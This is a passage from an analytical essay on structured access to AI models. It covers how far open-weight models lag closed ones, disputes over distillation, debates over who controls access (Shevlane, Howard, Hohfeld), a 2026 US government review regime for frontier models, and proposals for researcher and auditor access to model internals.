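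Connor Leahy, the student who had copied GPT-2, later joined the research collective EleutherAI and tried to build an equivalent of GPT-3, but Google's free computing was no longer enough. The group partnered with CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company that wanted to rent out chips, but a global chip shortage delayed deliveries. By February 2022, EleutherAI had published a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cameron had predicted that the barrier would last "a year, at best", but it lasted longer.

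OpenAI's controls could still work if other companies had similar models, as long as those companies also imposed rules. Cohere and AI21 sold access to such models under guidelines much like OpenAI's. Robin, of OpenAI's policy team, expected that training might one day cost billions of dollars and leave a few companies and governments well ahead, at least in some areas.

High costs keep students and small collectives from copying the best models, but a well-funded company could still train a comparable model and give it away, a possibility that the thesis mentions. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general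 index of capability. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks some time after January 2025, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag somewhat. Even ten months is much less than the lead OpenAI had with GPT-3.

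Access to a hosted model may help competitors catch up through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. These outputs can be better training material than ordinary text because an API may also reveal other words the model could have produced and how likely each one was. OpenAI seems to have had distillation in mind when it limited how much each user could use GPT-3 and, by default, showed only the five most likely words. Robin thought only one of the largest customers could collect enough outputs to matter, and only by deceiving OpenAI on a large scale.

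In 2026 the suspicion fell on rival developers. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro had restored the reputation of Chinese models, describes new complaints from Anthropic, OpenAI's first public report on its measures against distillation, and action by three US security agencies. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, replied that the gains in the earlier Kimi K3 came from its own architecture and not from copying existing models. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had strengthened their defences.

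That is a reasonable argument against the view that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, but it does not show that Moonshot used none. A company can design an original architecture and still train it partly on another model's answers, and outsiders do not know how well the new defences worked. The accusers also have a commercial interest in the matter. If distillation does explain much of the progress, a lab must weigh the benefits of wider access against giving competitors more chances to learn from its model. A small programme like Project Glasswing would then protect against copying as well as misuse.

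When others catch up within months, structured access can give defenders a head start but cannot stop the capability from spreading. With a lag of six or seven months from April 2026, the organisations in Project Glasswing had until October or November to repair their software, or perhaps longer because the model was so far ahead of the trend.

They also have to get fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 worked out flaws in Firefox from the published security fixes and produced working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. For harms that nobody can patch, such as fake sexual images of real people, a few months of restricted access mostly postpones the problem.

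## Who decides on access, and who can inspect the model

Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI decided which products could run on GPT-3. Under structured access, somebody always has to make decisions like these. Shevlane acknowledges the obvious criticism that this centralises power with AI developers. A company that sells access has a financial interest in the rules it writes, and a customer who disagrees with a decision may have nobody to appeal to.

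A developer's financial interest can lead it to approve a risky use because the customer pays well, or refuse a harmless one because the customer is a rival. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic sharply cut access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. An Anthropic co-founder said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. This may be ordinary business, but it shows that a developer can also use the controls that prevent criminal misuse to restrict its competitors.

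### Rules from outside the company

Shevlane replies that developers don't have to write the rules themselves. Governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and shopkeepers enforce the ban whether or not they agree with it. A government that prohibits some use of AI could likewise require developers to refuse to allow it. For instance, several US cities had banned their police from using facial recognition. Google already offered a facial recognition service that worked only on a fixed set of celebrities, and it limited who could use the service.

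A law of this kind needs an intermediary to enforce it. Once people can download a model, no intermediary can block prohibited uses, so structured access allows some regulation that would be unenforceable under open release.

However, the alcohol comparison assumes the kind of laws that few governments had for AI in 2022. Alcohol laws are public, a shopkeeper can check a customer's age in seconds, and a shop that loses its licence can usually go to court. The reply therefore described what structured access could become, and offered little protection to people using GPT-3 at the time.

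### Freedom, power and immunity

Shevlane also doubts that open release distributes power. He borrows the legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers. A person has a freedom to do something if they have no duty to refrain from it, and a power if they can change what other people are permitted to do. A villager who may graze sheep on the common has a freedom, while the council that sets the number of sheep has a power. Open release gives everyone the freedom to use a model as they like, but no power over how others use it.

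"Democratising" AI can therefore mean letting many people use the technology or letting many people influence how developers design and deploy it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues developed the point in *Democratising AI* (2023) by separating wider use, wider participation in development, a wider share of the profits and wider influence over governance. These goals can conflict. A company that publishes its model's weights helps more people use and build AI, but it usually makes that irreversible decision for everyone without asking them.

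The argument is right about what open release fails to give people, but it leaves out another of Hohfeld's categories, the immunity, which is a position that someone else has no power to change. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has something close to an immunity in practice, because the developer can't take the model away, raise its price or change what it does. API customers have no such protection. Shevlane accepts that the developer keeps its power unless a wider system of governance distributes it. Where no such system exists, open release at least limits what the developer can do to its users.

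In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, defended openness as a check on power and opposed proposals to license the most advanced models. He argued that people who hold a model's weights can do much more with it than people who send it text through an API, so restricting the weights gives a small group far greater abilities than everyone else. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of restriction fear, he argued, that group could dominate society, and anyone who wanted power would try to take control of the group. Howard preferred laws about harmful uses to laws about who may build or hold a model.

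The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) made a milder version of the case, praising open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the worry about concentrated power to the government. It argues that if a lab needs officials' approval to earn revenue, they can demand concessions, which might at first concern public safety but eventually extend to what a model is allowed to say.

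Howard makes a stronger case that a closed system is dangerous than that open release would remove the danger. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a company's own staff would keep an advantage over everyone else. A developer that published everything would still own far more computing power than its users. Downloading a model would also free criminals, as well as hospitals, from the developer's control.

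### Who gains from wide availability

Shevlane's remaining reply is that giving everyone a technology does not always spread power evenly. If handcuffs became widely available, the power to make arrests would still be concentrated, because the law authorises few people other than police officers to use them. Many AI systems similarly add to the power of people who already have legal authority, data or money. An employee, for example, cannot use a worker surveillance system to monitor their boss.

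This seems right for surveillance, which is useful mainly to those with authority over other people. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model that can draft legal documents or write software, because such a model partly replaces expensive staff and could help a small organisation more than a large one. Hacking fits the comparison worst, since attackers act without legal authority anyway. These examples are still consistent with Shevlane's conclusion, which is only that there is no simple relationship between wide availability and equality of power.

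Shevlane adds that a developer could deny its model to governments that want it for political repression. That assumes the developer can refuse. The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the US Department of Defense has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026. The company had tried to negotiate the terms for supplying AI for classified systems, and the administration went to court to defend labelling it a "supply chain risk". The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but the dispute shows that a company may face serious consequences for refusing its own government.

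### The US government steps in

Shevlane suggested that governments could regulate access directly, by setting standards for who should get which capabilities. In 2026 the US government began doing something like this, though it didn't publish the standards.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a classified test of how well models can hack, and any model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stressed in a summary that the order created no mandatory licensing. According to a legal analysis on the website Just Security, the order could not lawfully have done so because it cited no statute permitting it.

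Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for all users only days after launching them, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Structured access worked as Shevlane intended in one respect, because Anthropic could withdraw the models. But every user lost access because of one official order, as we would expect from Howard's argument.

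On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the administration. It said it was complying with a government request and that this should not become the normal way to release models. Hours later Anthropic announced the government would let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The administration agreed to a broad launch of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8 July.

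In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also included a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases. The two accounts can be reconciled, because officials can make a request without formally approving anything, and a company whose main rival has just lost two products has good reason to agree.

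Critics from different political camps concluded that the system was voluntary in name only. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, called it a de facto preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress later reached a similar conclusion. The sequence of events supports them, although OpenAI's twelve-day delay was much milder than what happened to Anthropic.

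The administration finished its framework at the start of August and showed it only to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents. During the 30-day review, a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that some open models would be exempt from the review. That exemption weakens the case for controlling a closed model if a downloadable one can do similar damage.

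In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy protects the biggest labs, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret on 13 October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

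The alcohol comparison therefore fails its first serious test, because a shopkeeper can look up the law, but most AI developers could not read these rules, and their customers had no published way to qualify as trusted partners. Government involvement moved some power from companies to the executive branch without making either more accountable. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly granting early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but no public rule would prevent it.

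By November the companies were again managing much of the access themselves. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and organisations apply for it through the company's own verification programmes, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public version, Fable 5.2, uses the same underlying model with added safeguards for hacking and biology. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November and made it available to paying subscribers that day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). These launches don't prove that the government has stepped back, because any review would have happened beforehand and could have stayed secret.

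Rules about release also leave some risks uncovered. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. A developer's staff can use a model for months before anyone outside has access, and a government agency can use one that the public never sees. The reported limits on employees during the 30-day review partly address this, but they last a month at most. Shevlane's definition has the same gap, since it concerns the interaction between a system and its user and barely addresses a developer's use of its own model.

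### A shared host and published criteria

Shevlane proposes an alternative decision-maker, a central organisation that would host models from many developers, employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities, and monitor whether users kept to the rules. He calls this "GitHub for structured access", after the website where programmers share code. It would help universities and small companies that cannot afford to run their own secure service. In the summary for GovAI, he also suggests that a company like OpenAI could hand its decisions to a trusted and neutral third party.

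A shared host would separate safety decisions from sales decisions. It would also stop users refused by one developer from going to a less careful one. But it would hold many valuable models in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves, and a bad decision or a government order would affect every model at once. If a shared host had been running Fable 5 and its competitors in June, the Commerce Department could have covered them all with one directive to that host.

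Cloud companies already host models. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that verified government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud, which Amazon runs for US public bodies. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so this arrangement is far from having a neutral body decide on access.

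The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change to the current US system. At present the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluations. The federal standards agency, NIST, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

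This sensibly separates the hacking test, which may have to stay classified, from the criteria for trusted partners, which could be public without helping an attacker much. The research centres depend on the government for money, not on AI companies, so they would be a better check on developers than on officials. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to provide the missing check on officials. Its proposal would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. That comes closest to the system of public rules and appeals that the alcohol comparison relies on.

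### What outside researchers can see

People who have no say over access could still hold a developer to account if they could examine its models. OpenAI's API let researchers study GPT-3's truthfulness and biases by sending it questions and recording the answers. Interpretability research requires more access than this because it tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it.

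Shevlane proposes that researchers upload their analysis tools to the developer, which would run them on the private model and send back the results. Scientists already study confidential health records in a similar way. Alternatively, approved researchers could get a login with deeper access if they promise not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. The summary for GovAI adds that developers could offer copies saved at earlier stages of training, to let researchers see when an ability or a fault first appeared. Shevlane leaves open how much a developer can reveal about a model's inner workings before someone could use the information to copy the model.

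In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager examined the practical question of what access different kinds of research require. Researchers often need to fine-tune a model or compare it with related models, including versions without the later safety training. They also need to know which version they are using, in case the company updates it without telling them. Bucknall and Trager recommended research APIs that would offer more access than the commercial service.

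Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that audits need still more access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and may never try the input that causes a dangerous failure. White-box access, which includes the weights and internal calculations, lets the auditor search for such inputs systematically, or fine-tune the model to find out whether safety training is hiding any of its abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, training data and the developer's own test results. They thought developers could allow all this without handing over a copy of the model, since auditors could work through a secure interface or on the developer's premises. They therefore support Shevlane's design on that point, but want it to give auditors more access than most developers offered.

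The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, already uses a version of the remote method to run large open-weight models for researchers who lack the hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe the system in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). A researcher writes a short program that might give the model a sentence, record the numbers at one layer of the network, change some of them and record how the output changes. The program runs on the Fabric's computers, and the researcher gets back only the results.

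This shows that remote experiments on a model's internals are practical, even for very large models. It doesn't show that they are safe for a private model, because anyone can already download the weights of the models involved. A developer that keeps its weights private would have to inspect each researcher's program or limit what it could return, since an unrestricted program could return the weights. The developer would then know what every researcher was looking for and could block a study it found inconvenient.

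An auditor who read only a developer's published reports could be too optimistic about the model if the developer had left out the most worrying examples. Casper and colleagues propose showing auditors internal documents, which would reduce that risk, though readers of the audit would have to take the auditor's word for what those documents contained. This inspection also depends on the developer's cooperation unless governments require it, as Shevlane suggested they could for widely used models.

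Governments can restrict inspection too. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials review new models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Even the institute, a government body with its own specialist testers, may now have to wait for the US review.
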